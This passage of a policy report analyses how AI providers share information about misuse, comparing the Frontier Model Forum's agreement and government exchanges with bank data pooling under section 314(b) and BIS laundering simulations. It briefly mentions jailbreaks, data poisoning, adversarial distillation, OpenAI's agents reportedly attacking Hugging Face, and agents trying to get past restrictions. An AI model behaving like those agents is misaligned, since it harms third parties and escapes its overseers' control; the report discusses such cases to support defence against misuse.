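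The calculation also assumed that the providers knew they were dealing with one actor. In practice, the first provider has an account with two signals, the second may have thousands of accounts with two signals, and nobody knows which ones belong to the same actor. If there is only a 50% chance that the other accounts belong to the same actor, their three signals count for roughly half as much. The combined odds are then about 5 to 1, or 83%, and the first provider wouldn't act. If the chance is 10%, its confidence is only about 50%. The providers in this example need to be about 90% sure of the link before pooling changes what they do.

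The result also depends on how common malicious accounts are, which outsiders don't know. If one account in 1,000 were malicious, four signals would be enough for 91% confidence. The three providers working separately would still reach only 9%, 9% and 1%.

Many actors leave strong evidence with a single provider. A user who openly asks for help with extortion may give that provider all the evidence it needs, as did the official who pasted status reports on harassment into ChatGPT. Pooling records adds most when each provider has only weak evidence, so its value depends on how many operations fit that description. The published cases can't show how many do.

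### Simulated money laundering

The most similar large experiments come from banking. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has twice simulated banks looking for money launderers, both separately and together.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The simulation included launderers who used smurfing or moved money through layers of accounts at different institutions. The project then compared how many launderers various methods could find using data from one institution, one country, or all six countries.

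Fixed rules, which many banks use, found up to 25% of the launderers when each institution worked alone. Machine-learning models found more than twice as many with the same data. When the models had data from all six countries, the best one found about 80%. That model was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts.

The BIS says that pooling could improve performance by up to three times, but that figure compares pooled machine learning with rule-based detection at separate banks. Much of the improvement came from the better models, which a bank could adopt without sharing anything. Since those models already found over 50% of launderers at separate banks, pooling raised detection by a factor of about 1.6 at most.

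Pooling had a clearer effect on false alarms. Using one institution's data, most of the models trained on labelled examples produced about 40% fewer false alarms than the rules, and about 75% fewer using a whole country's. So pooling data within a country removed about 35 of every 60 false alarms that remained when banks used these models separately.

The researchers also tested a model that institutions trained together without sharing their payment records. It found about twice as many launderers as the rules did and produced 40% fewer false alarms, which is close to how the machine-learning models performed at separate institutions. It could also miss the connections between launderers. This suggests that AI providers could help one another judge requests by sharing what they have learned about what fraud looks like, but that this would do little to link accounts.

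We shouldn't expect real banks to find 80% of launderers by copying Aurora. The researchers chose laundering schemes they considered ideal for demonstrating the project's aims, so pooling data was likely to help. They also assumed that no data were missing, that every institution used the same format, and that launderers' habits stayed the same. Real launderers change their methods, and banks often don't know which past customers laundered money. The comparison between pooled and separate data is more informative than the 80% because the researchers tested every method on the same simulated launderers, but it applies only to schemes like those simulated. The BIS Innovation Hub itself calls for large pilots with real data.

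The follow-up, BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, found a smaller benefit. Working with the Bank of England, researchers used anonymised bank data to create 1.8 million artificial accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions over a year. About 1% of the accounts were illicit, belonging to 2,000 laundering schemes of ten kinds. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and 49% when they could also use risk scores from the payment system, which has data on transfers between all the banks but little about the customers. Each test flagged the same number of accounts and used equivalent models, so better models can't explain the gain.

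The improvement was greater for kinds of laundering that were new to the models, where detection rose from 33% to 41%, and for schemes that ran through many accounts at many banks. The payment system was much less useful against schemes with fewer accounts and a mix of payment methods, such as cash and large transfers. Overall, the researchers describe "a material, but small improvement" in detection.

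Part of the reason is that the payment system covered more banks but had less detail about each account. On its own, it found only 39% of illicit accounts, fewer than the banks did. Banks that relied entirely on its scores would have done worse than with their own monitoring. They did best when they used past investigations to learn when to trust the scores. An AI provider that receives a warning from a competitor is in a similar position, and would probably do better to weigh the warning against its own records than to ban the account automatically.

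This kind of learning requires confirmed cases. Hertha's payment-system models found 39% of illicit accounts when trained on labelled examples. When they had to look for unusual patterns without labels, they found only 6%, and more than nine in ten of their alarms were false. AI companies would have few confirmed examples of cross-provider misuse like A2Z to learn from.

Payment records are also easier to link than records of AI use. A transfer between two banks has a sender and a recipient, so the two banks' records can be matched, and Aurora's best model relied on these connections. A portrait from one company's model and a letter from another's have no such connection. Pooled records from AI providers would remain separate accounts until someone found a detail that linked them, so pooling would probably add less against careful actors than it did in the BIS simulations.

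### What the pool would not contain

Pooling records can't reveal what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer. If two of the five signals in the example arose on a private computer, providers that shared all their records and linked the accounts perfectly would have only three signals and 9% confidence.

This blind spot may grow, because threat actors may move more tasks to open models as these become more powerful, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI suggested that the group whose surveillance code mentioned Llama might have wanted to "break up their signal", though he said there could be many other reasons. Even so, some people keep using commercial models when they have alternatives, as the Chinese official with the status reports did.

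Providers can't share records they haven't kept, which limits what they could contribute about customers with zero-retention contracts. Slow exchanges are also a problem. The fake-dating studio reached thousands of people in only two weeks, so providers that exchanged records once a month could easily have been too late.

Much of the other evidence lies outside the AI industry. CyberScoop reports that the Chinese law-enforcement operation had thousands of fake social media accounts, and the social networks hold those records. Web hosts may know who pays for a fake news site, and the victim of a romance scam knows the supposed lover asked for money. Banks have the same difficulty. The BIS Innovation Hub notes that payment data alone may not reveal launderers who move money by mispricing traded goods, because investigators also need invoices and shipping records.

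Sometimes only an AI provider has the evidence that links two parts of an operation. In February 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that posted English comments on X attacking the dissident Cai Xia and placed Spanish articles criticising the United States on Latin American news sites. Both were public, but Nimmo told Axios that OpenAI could not have connected them without seeing how the operators used its models. For an influence operation like this one, an exchange between one AI provider and one social network might reveal more than an exchange among several AI providers.

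## How do AI developers share information about misuse now?

An AI developer that catches someone misusing its models can publish what it found, contact another company directly, or pass information to some of its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body. Public reports can reach every provider, but they come late and omit most of the details that would identify an account. Direct referrals can be faster and more specific, but they depend on one company knowing whom to tell. Outsiders rarely learn of them. The FMF has the most formal arrangement, though its rules seem much better suited to sharing information about hackers and would-be weapon makers than about scammers and propagandists.

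### Public reports

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Google's security researchers also publish a series, which includes Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

The main advantage of these reports is that anyone can read them. AI providers, social networks and web hosts can learn from them without joining a group or signing an agreement. OpenAI made the A2Z connection by reading what Anthropic had published.

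However, the reports are slow. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public may have learned of some of them nine months after the disruption. Anthropic says it also shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so some companies may have heard about these cases sooner.

The reports also leave out much of what another provider would need to find the same actor, partly because the actor can read them too. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) says that after Microsoft exposed an Iranian influence operation, one of the operation's ChatGPT users asked for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. Publishing such a person's email address or payment details would alert them to change those details, and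 might expose a bystander whose identity they had stolen. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) lists five web domains that the operation used, but no details of its ChatGPT accounts. Another provider can still search its own records for users who mentioned those domains.

AI developers don't publish case studies of most of the accounts they ban. Anthropic's public reports describe only a few cyber operations in detail, but a separate analysis by the company draws on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

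### Direct referrals

The Iranian operation is also the best-documented example of companies combining what they know. Microsoft reported on some of the operation's websites in August 2024, and the report helped OpenAI find a group of ChatGPT accounts within about a week. The operation used them to write long articles for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative, and short comments for about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Finding the ChatGPT accounts let OpenAI connect the websites with the social media posts for the first time.

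Microsoft therefore helped by publishing information rather than sharing it privately. OpenAI later shared intelligence privately with contacts in government, political campaigns and industry. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta had each known about a different part of the operation.

Despite this sharing, people probably linked to the same operation were again using ChatGPT by June 2025 to write comments for fake accounts on X, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025).

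Meta took part in this case as a social network, although it also develops AI models. The clearest known referral from one AI developer to another is the tip from OpenAI that led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya. There have probably been others. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had shared "relevant indicators" about a Russian-speaking malware developer with industry partners, and it made a similar statement about a group of Korean-speaking hackers. But it did not name the partners, which may have been security firms rather than AI developers, or say whether any of them found matching accounts. The reports therefore don't show how often AI developers warn one another.

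Companies don't publish how long referrals take either. OpenAI's quick use of Microsoft's report suggests that a provider can act within days on a good lead. But the company with the lead has to know who else needs it. In the Stop News case, OpenAI couldn't identify the service that had made the videos, so it had no obvious company to contact.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

A standing group can partly solve this problem, because a member can warn all the others at once. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one such group, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced AI models.

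The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members may share. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" covers ways to defeat a model's protections, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). "Threats" covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them. "Capabilities of concern" covers model abilities that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

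The threats category is the most relevant to cross-provider misuse, because its examples include "potential threat actors" and "cyber-threat indicators". A provider would need information of this kind to find the same actor among its own users. A warning about a new jailbreak helps a provider block the technique, but not identify who is using it.

The agreement also limits what members may do with the information they receive. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May of that year, lists nine permitted uses:

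- detecting threats, including through indicators and profiles of threat actors
- developing safer models, for example by training them on artificial examples that address known gaps
- planning how to respond to safety and security incidents
- evaluating models
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks
- conducting safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- improving systems that look for unusual behaviour, unauthorized access or "potential misuse"
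- finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

All nine items on the list serve safety or security, so a member should not use a competitor's warning to gain a commercial advantage. The list doesn't mention banning accounts. A ban seems consistent with the list if the member that received the warning has done its own investigation, but the brief doesn't discuss what should happen to a customer whom another member has named.

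The FMF says it has built legal and technical systems that let members exchange information confidentially. It says the sharing is ongoing, but doesn't say how quickly a warning reaches the other members or how soon they act on it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in an update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests about subjects such as biology that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May, the FMF added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

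These documents don't say how many items the members shared or how many abusive accounts they caught as a result, and they give no example of a threat actor that one member found with another's help. The February statement covers all three categories, so members have presumably shared some information about threat actors, but outsiders can't tell how often.

No later figures seem to have appeared. In September 2026 the February update was still at the top of the Frontier Model Forum's news list. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a more recent project, a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is and how easily attackers could find and use it. The draft is open for comment until 21 December. A common scale should help members compare warnings about jailbreaks, but it won't show how many warnings they exchange.

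Some participants in other exchanges do give figures. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, says his security company contributes several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group that shares evidence of attacks. A large number doesn't prove that an exchange is useful, since many indicators may be irrelevant to most members. The FMF's executive director told a House subcommittee in June that channels for sharing AI risks should focus on "signal rather than volume" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That is reasonable, but the FMF could publish a rough count of warnings, and of the accounts members banned because of them, without revealing anything about the people involved.

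### Which operations does the agreement cover?

Members can share only information that fits one of the three categories, so a scammer's email address would have to fit one of them. The phrase "potential misuse" in the list of permitted uses does not widen what they can share, because that list only limits what a recipient may do with information after another member has shared it.

The threats category covers attacks on models, but most of the misuse described so far is not an attack on a model. A fraudster who asks for a love letter to deceive someone else hasn't broken into the service or tricked the model into ignoring its rules. Whether the fraudster's details fit the category therefore seems to depend less on the fraud than on how the fraudster got access.

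The table applies the FMF's public descriptions to several kinds of misuse. The members may interpret the agreement more broadly.

| Operation | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a jailbreak to get advice on making a biological weapon | Yes | The user is manipulating a model, and the FMF names biological weapons as a key risk |
| Hackers attack companies using a stolen AI key, as suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters did | Yes | The hackers have no right to use the key, and the FMF names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk |
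| An official in China uses ChatGPT to polish reports on harassing dissidents | Perhaps | OpenAI does not allow access from China, but the harassment itself fits none of the categories |
| A banned scammer comes back under a false name | Perhaps | The provider has withdrawn the scammer's access, but the scam itself fits none of the categories |
| A scammer writes love letters from an ordinary account in a country where the service is available | Doubtful | The scammer has the same access as any other customer and isn't manipulating the model |
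| A marketing company uses such an account to write articles for an influence operation | Doubtful | The same reasons apply |

This means that if two people run identical scams, one with a stolen key and one with a key they paid for, members could clearly share details only of the first, even though both would do the same harm to victims.

There is some evidence that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) takes an interest in ordinary misuse. When it announced the agreement, it said it had tried out briefings on lessons from its members' publications, including OpenAI's threat reports, and had helped notify researchers at other member firms. OpenAI's reports describe many scams and influence operations. However, the FMF didn't say which lessons it had passed on, and the reports were already public. Such lessons help companies judge requests more than link accounts.

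The FMF argues that focusing on a limited set of risks lets it bring together the teams who work on them, and that a vague mandate could flood members with information they can't use. A company's biological weapons experts, for example, would gain little from warnings about fake dating profiles. The same reasoning also supports a separate channel for the teams that investigate fraud and influence operations, but the FMF hasn't announced one.

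We know of a second FMF member that could have had records of the user in only two of the eight OpenAI cases discussed earlier, A2Z and No Bell. (Meta is a member, but it can't see what people do with private copies of Llama.) Both cases were influence operations, so it is doubtful that the agreement, with its narrow scope, would have covered them.

### Do companies share more when they are the victims?

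The best-known use of the FMF to catch a particular kind of actor concerns distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes "adversarial", with the provider as the victim, when an outsider does it against the provider's terms, usually to copy abilities that were expensive to develop.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from the office of Sen. Adam Schiff, puts the scale at roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also reach. As with smurfing, where money launderers split a large sum into many small transactions, the scale becomes clear only after someone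 links the accounts. In September the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic said it had disrupted attacks from seven China-based labs.

Distillation may also be misuse that spans several providers. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek had continued to extract results from American models, including by increasingly sophisticated methods. If OpenAI and Anthropic are both right, DeepSeek was collecting answers from at least two providers.

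Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were responding by sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation and identify who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Anthropic, Google and the FMF declined to comment. The story did not include the number of accounts the sharing had helped to find.

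It would make sense for companies to share more readily when they are protecting themselves. According to one anonymous source in the story, US officials think that unauthorized distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. A company that helps to stop it may therefore protect its own sales. Helping competitors stop a romance scammer takes time and carries some legal risk, and it mostly benefits strangers.

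However, information about distillation is also easier to share, for reasons unrelated to who the victim is. Distillation campaigns involve huge volumes of requests, which leave more evidence than a scammer's requests for a few love letters. Fraudulent accounts also fit the agreement's threats category fairly well, because the people behind them are getting access that the provider would have refused. Finally, there is a public safety argument for stopping distillation. Meserole told Congress that it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can use the copy freely if the copy's developer releases it.

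Companies have their own interest in stopping distillation, but sources in the Hindustan Times story said that sharing about it was still limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. A pending bill is meant to address this problem. Companies also sometimes share information when others are the victims, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the operation in Kenya. The companies' own losses are probably part of the reason distillation has received so much attention, but one example isn't enough to tell how large a part.

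### Government bodies and other new exchanges

Many AI developers also have voluntary arrangements to share information with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FMF's May brief says a developer might use such an arrangement to share, for example, a model's new abilities or early results from internal tests. The brief's examples don't include details of abusive accounts, but OpenAI and Anthropic say they also share threat intelligence with the authorities.

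The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) dedicated to AI. Several industries have an ISAC, through which companies exchange security warnings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the task of setting up the AI center to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director.

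Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that a draft memo was going through the government, but that officials were still considering several options and he had no timeline. He said the government wanted to get the center right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to create a parallel group.

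The center doesn't appear to have opened by early November 2026. In June Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster. In July Hersman (2026) was still arguing for an "AI threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. More recently the White House has promoted a new AI task force, but Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the task force have left out CISA. Experts told him that it could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency. The omission also makes it less clear who will finish the work on the ISAC.

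Even if it opens, the center may do little about scams or influence operations. The Action Plan describes its purpose as sharing "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The center would probably be useful for warnings about AI-written malware or sophisticated phishing. The administration also intended it partly for sharing information about distillation.

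The US government has moved faster on software flaws. Under an executive order, the White House created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would share this information. According to Mondaq, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage Gold Eagle together. It collects reports of flaws that AI models have found in software, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to the people who need them.

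Gold Eagle doesn't handle abusive accounts, although it involves AI developers and security threats. If Claude found a flaw in a hospital's software, Anthropic could report the flaw to Gold Eagle. But Gold Eagle would be the wrong place to report a user who was exploiting the flaw to steal patients' records, and even the hospital would have to report the attack through the usual channels for cybersecurity incidents.

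The technology industry has started the sort of parallel group that Andersen hoped to avoid. In July 2026, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, days after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes the alliance's plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI systems, such as when an agent tries to get past a restriction and fails.

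SAFE was still a draft when the alliance announced it in August, and it mainly covers AI systems that go wrong, not people who misuse them. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that the alliance includes Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. An Nvidia executive conceded that companies will always ask whether sharing is in their interest, but said hundreds of companies were waiting to join.

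The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could reach more providers by opening its agreement to them. In February 2026, it said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. It was still working on this in May and has not publicly named any non-member participant. The plan might also miss many of the providers that matter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models appear in several of OpenAI's cases, are unlikely to join a group that shares information about Chinese distillation. A small company that makes talking newsreaders might be more willing to join, but it may not count as a frontier AI company.

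## How does section 314(b) let banks share suspicions?

The members of the Frontier Model Forum share information under an agreement they wrote themselves. US banks can share information under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which shields them from lawsuits when they tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorism.

Congress passed the Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Treasury issued the first rule for section 314(b) the following March, in FinCEN's *Special Information Sharing Procedures To Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity* (2002). The document called sharing information to fight terrorism and money laundering a goal "of paramount importance". Section 314(b) covers what financial institutions tell one another, and is separate from section 314(a), which covers requests to them from law enforcement agencies.

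Without section 314(b), a bank that told a competitor about a customer's deposits risked a lawsuit from that customer, which it could avoid by keeping quiet. The customer could invoke federal privacy law, such as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which restricts what financial institutions do with customers' personal information. They could also rely on state law or on a promise of confidentiality in the account agreement. They might have had a claim even if the bank's suspicion was correct, because the complaint would be about the disclosure.

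Section 314(b) lets banks share suspicions but does not require them to. A bank can ignore another bank's request, and many institutions never join the programme.

### The procedure

Under the current rule, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, sharing is open to financial institutions that must run an anti-money-laundering programme, meaning internal procedures for spotting and reporting suspicious activity. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) lists banks, casinos, insurance companies, securities brokers, money transmitters and other money services businesses, credit card operators, dealers in jewels and several others, but not social networks or AI developers.

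An association of financial institutions can also take part if all its members are eligible. The organisation running it doesn't have to be a financial institution, so a software company can operate a platform where banks share suspicions.

An institution that wants to share must first notify FinCEN. The statute required "notice" to the Treasury but left unclear whether institutions had to give it before every exchange. In 2002 the Treasury decided that one notice a year was enough, since this was less work for banks and still told the Treasury which of them were sharing. Institutions now register through an online portal and must renew the notice every year. The rule does not require anyone to show FinCEN the individual requests and replies.

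Before sharing anything, the institution must take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has also notified FinCEN. It can look at FinCEN's list of participants or ask the other institution directly.

The two can then exchange information about people, organisations and countries in order to identify and, where appropriate, report activities that they suspect may involve money laundering or terrorism. The rule allows a recipient to use the information for only three purposes:

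- identifying and reporting money laundering or terrorist activity
- deciding whether to open or keep an account, or to carry out a transaction
- complying with its other duties under the anti-money-laundering rules.

A bank may therefore close an account because of what another bank told it, but it may not use the information to decide which of a competitor's customers to try to win over.

Finally, each institution must have adequate procedures to keep the information secure and confidential. It meets this requirement if it protects the information the way the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already requires it to protect its own customers' data.

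### What the safe harbor covers

The protection in the statute, as compiled in GovInfo's *USA PATRIOT Act* (2023), is broad. An institution that shares under section 314(b) is not liable "to any person" under:

- any federal law or regulation
- any state's constitution, laws or regulations, or those of a local government
- any contract or other enforceable agreement, including an arbitration agreement.

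This protection from liability covers both the disclosure and any failure to tell the customer about it. Under section 314(c), such sharing also does not violate the privacy provisions of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

An institution loses the protection to the extent that it fails to notify FinCEN, fails to check that the other institution has done so, uses the information for another purpose or doesn't keep it secure. Only the institution that broke a condition loses protection, so a bank that shared properly should keep its own even if the recipient misuses the information.

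A bank does not lose its protection just for being wrong about a customer. If it did, banks would probably share only when they were nearly certain, and would then have less need of one another's evidence. But an innocent customer may therefore have no remedy against the bank that shared the suspicion.

The safe harbor covers disclosures, but its text does not mention what a bank does afterwards, such as closing an account. It also gives no protection against claims under foreign law.

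The safe harbor also does not stop a customer from suing and arguing that the bank broke the conditions. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, makes this point in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. The statute is clearly worded, but Stipano adds that no court has ever tested the safe harbor.

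### Keeping reports secret

Banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to FinCEN, when they suspect certain crimes. A bank subject to the SAR rules must file one if information from another bank gives it reason to suspect money laundering or terrorism. In urgent cases, it must also phone law enforcement immediately.

Under section 314(b), a bank may tell another bank the facts behind a suspicious activity report (SAR), such as the customer's name, the date and size of a deposit and what the customer said about it. It may not share the SAR itself or reveal that one exists. According to America's Credit Unions' *“Fraud” and the 314(b) Safe Harbor*, which quotes FinCEN's 2026 guidance, a bank may also share its decision to close an account.

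The prohibition also covers information that would reveal that no SAR exists, as Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) explains. Otherwise, banks could answer "no" whenever they hadn't filed a report, and a refusal to answer would suggest that they had.

As an exception, banks that are considering a joint SAR, or have filed one, may discuss it freely among themselves. FinCEN suggests filing jointly when that would be the most efficient way to give law enforcement useful information. It also encourages banks to mention in a SAR when section 314(b) helped them, so that it can collect examples of the programme's benefits.

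A separate federal provision, which Wolters Kluwer's *Liability shield* quotes, protects institutions from liability for filing SARs with the government and for not telling the customer about them. A bank that shares a suspicion and then reports it therefore relies on two safe harbors, one for sharing and one for reporting.

### How FinCEN widened its guidance

The statute mentions only terrorism and money laundering, but banks also want to warn one another about fraud. FinCEN has addressed this in guidance that it has revised twice since 2009, each time giving banks more freedom to share information.

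When FinCEN announced the 2009 guidance, it gave mortgage fraud as an example of what banks might share information about. Its director at the time, James Freis, explained that "fraud generates dirty money", which criminals then have to launder. However, banks still had to connect what they shared to laundering. According to Jones Day's *FinCEN Broadens Uses of Safe-Harbor Protections for Sharing of Information* (2020), they looked for a link to a defined transaction or to a "specified unlawful activity", a crime listed in the federal money-laundering law. This was difficult for a bank that had caught a fraud early. If someone was recruiting students to receive stolen money in their accounts, for example, there might not yet be a transaction.

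In December 2020 FinCEN rescinded the 2009 guidance and removed this difficulty. A bank now needed only a reasonable basis to believe that the information related to activities that may involve money laundering or terrorism. It no longer had to identify the proceeds of a particular crime or conclude that the activity was definitely suspicious. The activities could include attempted transactions and attempts to recruit "money mules", people who move criminals' money through their own accounts. FinCEN also confirmed that banks could share personal details, video footage and network addresses, and that they could share information by telephone.

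On 12 June 2026 FinCEN replaced the 2020 fact sheet with a new one, and the most prominent change concerns fraud. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced that institutions may share information about "suspected fraud, money laundering, terrorist financing, or other specified unlawful activities". The programme's web page, FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)*, is worded more cautiously and describes the safe harbor as covering possible terrorist activity or money laundering, "which may include information about fraud".

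FinCEN argues that a bank that suspects fraud usually has reason to suspect money laundering too. Many kinds of fraud, including mail, wire and bank fraud, are on the list of specified unlawful activities, and moving the proceeds of a listed crime to further or conceal it is money laundering. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* reports that a suspicion of fraud is now enough by itself for banks to share information under section 314(b).

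This argument is strong when a victim's money has already moved, which is often how a bank notices a fraud. It is weaker when the fraud failed, because there may be no proceeds to launder. Stipano told American Banker that the statute covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself, and that a court might not accept FinCEN's interpretation. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, thought the new fact sheet gave banks much of the clarity they wanted, but acknowledged that guidance isn't binding in the way a law or regulation is. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has asked Congress for a clear safe harbor.

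Stipano also doubted that the fact sheet was very new, and the earlier documents support him. FinCEN used fraud as an example in 2009, and in 2020 it said that banks could use section 314(b) to address fraud and cybercrime "where appropriate". The main difference is that a bank no longer has to work out for itself how a suspected fraud connects to laundering.

The 2026 fact sheet also says explicitly that banks may share information in real time. This was probably lawful already, since neither the statute nor the rule requires a delay and the 2020 fact sheet allowed telephone calls. But speed matters more for fraud than for much other crime, because a scammer can quickly move a victim's money from one bank to a mule's account at another. American Banker reports that, according to the Federal Trade Commission, consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, and that the largest losses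 came from payments through banks.

Another change is that an institution may share information even if it has no reason to think the recipient has any connection with the customer. OCC's *Notification* (2026), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, confirms this. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) traces the permission to the rule, which lets recipients use information when deciding whether to open an account. A warning about a possible future customer would be pointless if it could go only to banks that already had that customer. Recipients may also use warnings to improve their monitoring systems. The drawback is that a mistaken suspicion can now spread to many banks that would otherwise never have heard of the customer.

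According to the fact sheet, the safe harbor covers sharing with a foreign bank only if US law requires that bank to run an anti-money-laundering programme and it has registered with FinCEN. Many foreign affiliates of US banks presumably don't qualify. A US bank may still pass them information it received under section 314(b), but only for the permitted purposes and without the safe harbor. Clyde & Co notes that in September 2025 FinCEN had encouraged sharing with foreign institutions outside section 314(b), on the grounds that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, does not prohibit it. Banks that do this have to consider other US privacy laws and the other country's laws.

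### Three banks and $27,000

Suppose a man called Ellis deposits $9,000 in cash at each of three banks on the same day. At Bank A, he says the money came from his café and asks the clerk how large a deposit has to be before the bank reports it. The clerk tells the bank's investigators, who find past transfers from his account to accounts in his name at Banks B and C. They suspect that he is splitting up a larger sum to launder it.

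Bank A has registered with FinCEN, and it checks the participant list to confirm that Banks B and C have too. It then sends them Ellis's name and date of birth, the details of his deposit and his question to the clerk, and asks whether they have seen anything similar. Banks B and C don't have to reply, but both decide to. They check that Bank A is on the list, search their own records and each reply to the other two banks in a secure group exchange.

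| Bank | What it knew before | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ellis deposited $9,000, said it came from his café and asked about reporting; he had accounts at B and C | He made two more deposits of $9,000 that day and told Bank C a different story |
| B | Ellis deposited $9,000, which looked ordinary | He made the same deposit at A and C, asked about reporting and gave conflicting explanations |
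| C | Ellis deposited $9,000 and said that he had sold a car | He made the same deposit at A and B, asked about reporting and told Bank A that the money came from a café |

Each bank now knows about all $27,000. That doesn't require any of them to file the report on large cash transactions, but all three have reason to suspect money laundering, so they have to file a SAR. They agree to file a joint one that describes the three deposits, the two explanations and the question about reporting. Without the exchange, FinCEN might have received a report from Bank A about one odd deposit, and nothing from the other two.

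The replies could also have cleared Ellis. If Banks B and C had found no recent cash deposits, Bank A might have decided that one deposit and a curious question weren't worth reporting. FinCEN lists this as a benefit of sharing, because fuller information sometimes shows that a bank doesn't need to file a SAR.

The exchange happened only because Ellis made Bank A suspicious. If he had said nothing and all three deposits had looked ordinary, no bank would have had grounds to send a request, since section 314(b) lets banks share suspicions but not pool all their records to look for suspicious activity. Bank A also knew which banks to ask. If it hadn't known about the other accounts, the 2026 guidance would have let it send the warning to a larger group of registered banks, but it might then have told dozens of banks about a man who had never been their customer.

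The banks don't have to tell Ellis that they discussed him, and they aren't allowed to tell him about the SAR. Each bank can use what it learned to decide whether to keep him as a customer, so he could lose all three accounts without finding out why.

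## Why do many financial institutions not use section 314(b)?

The three banks that caught Ellis had all registered with FinCEN, and two of them answered a request they could have ignored. Real exchanges can fail because a bank has not registered or because it does not answer. According to FinCEN, about 7,200 US institutions had registered to share under section 314(b) in the year to September 2025, and about 1,690 mentioned the section in at least one suspicious activity report (SAR).

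Whether 7,200 is a low number depends on how many institutions could take part. Published figures support anything from 2% to roughly half.

### Where the 2% figure comes from

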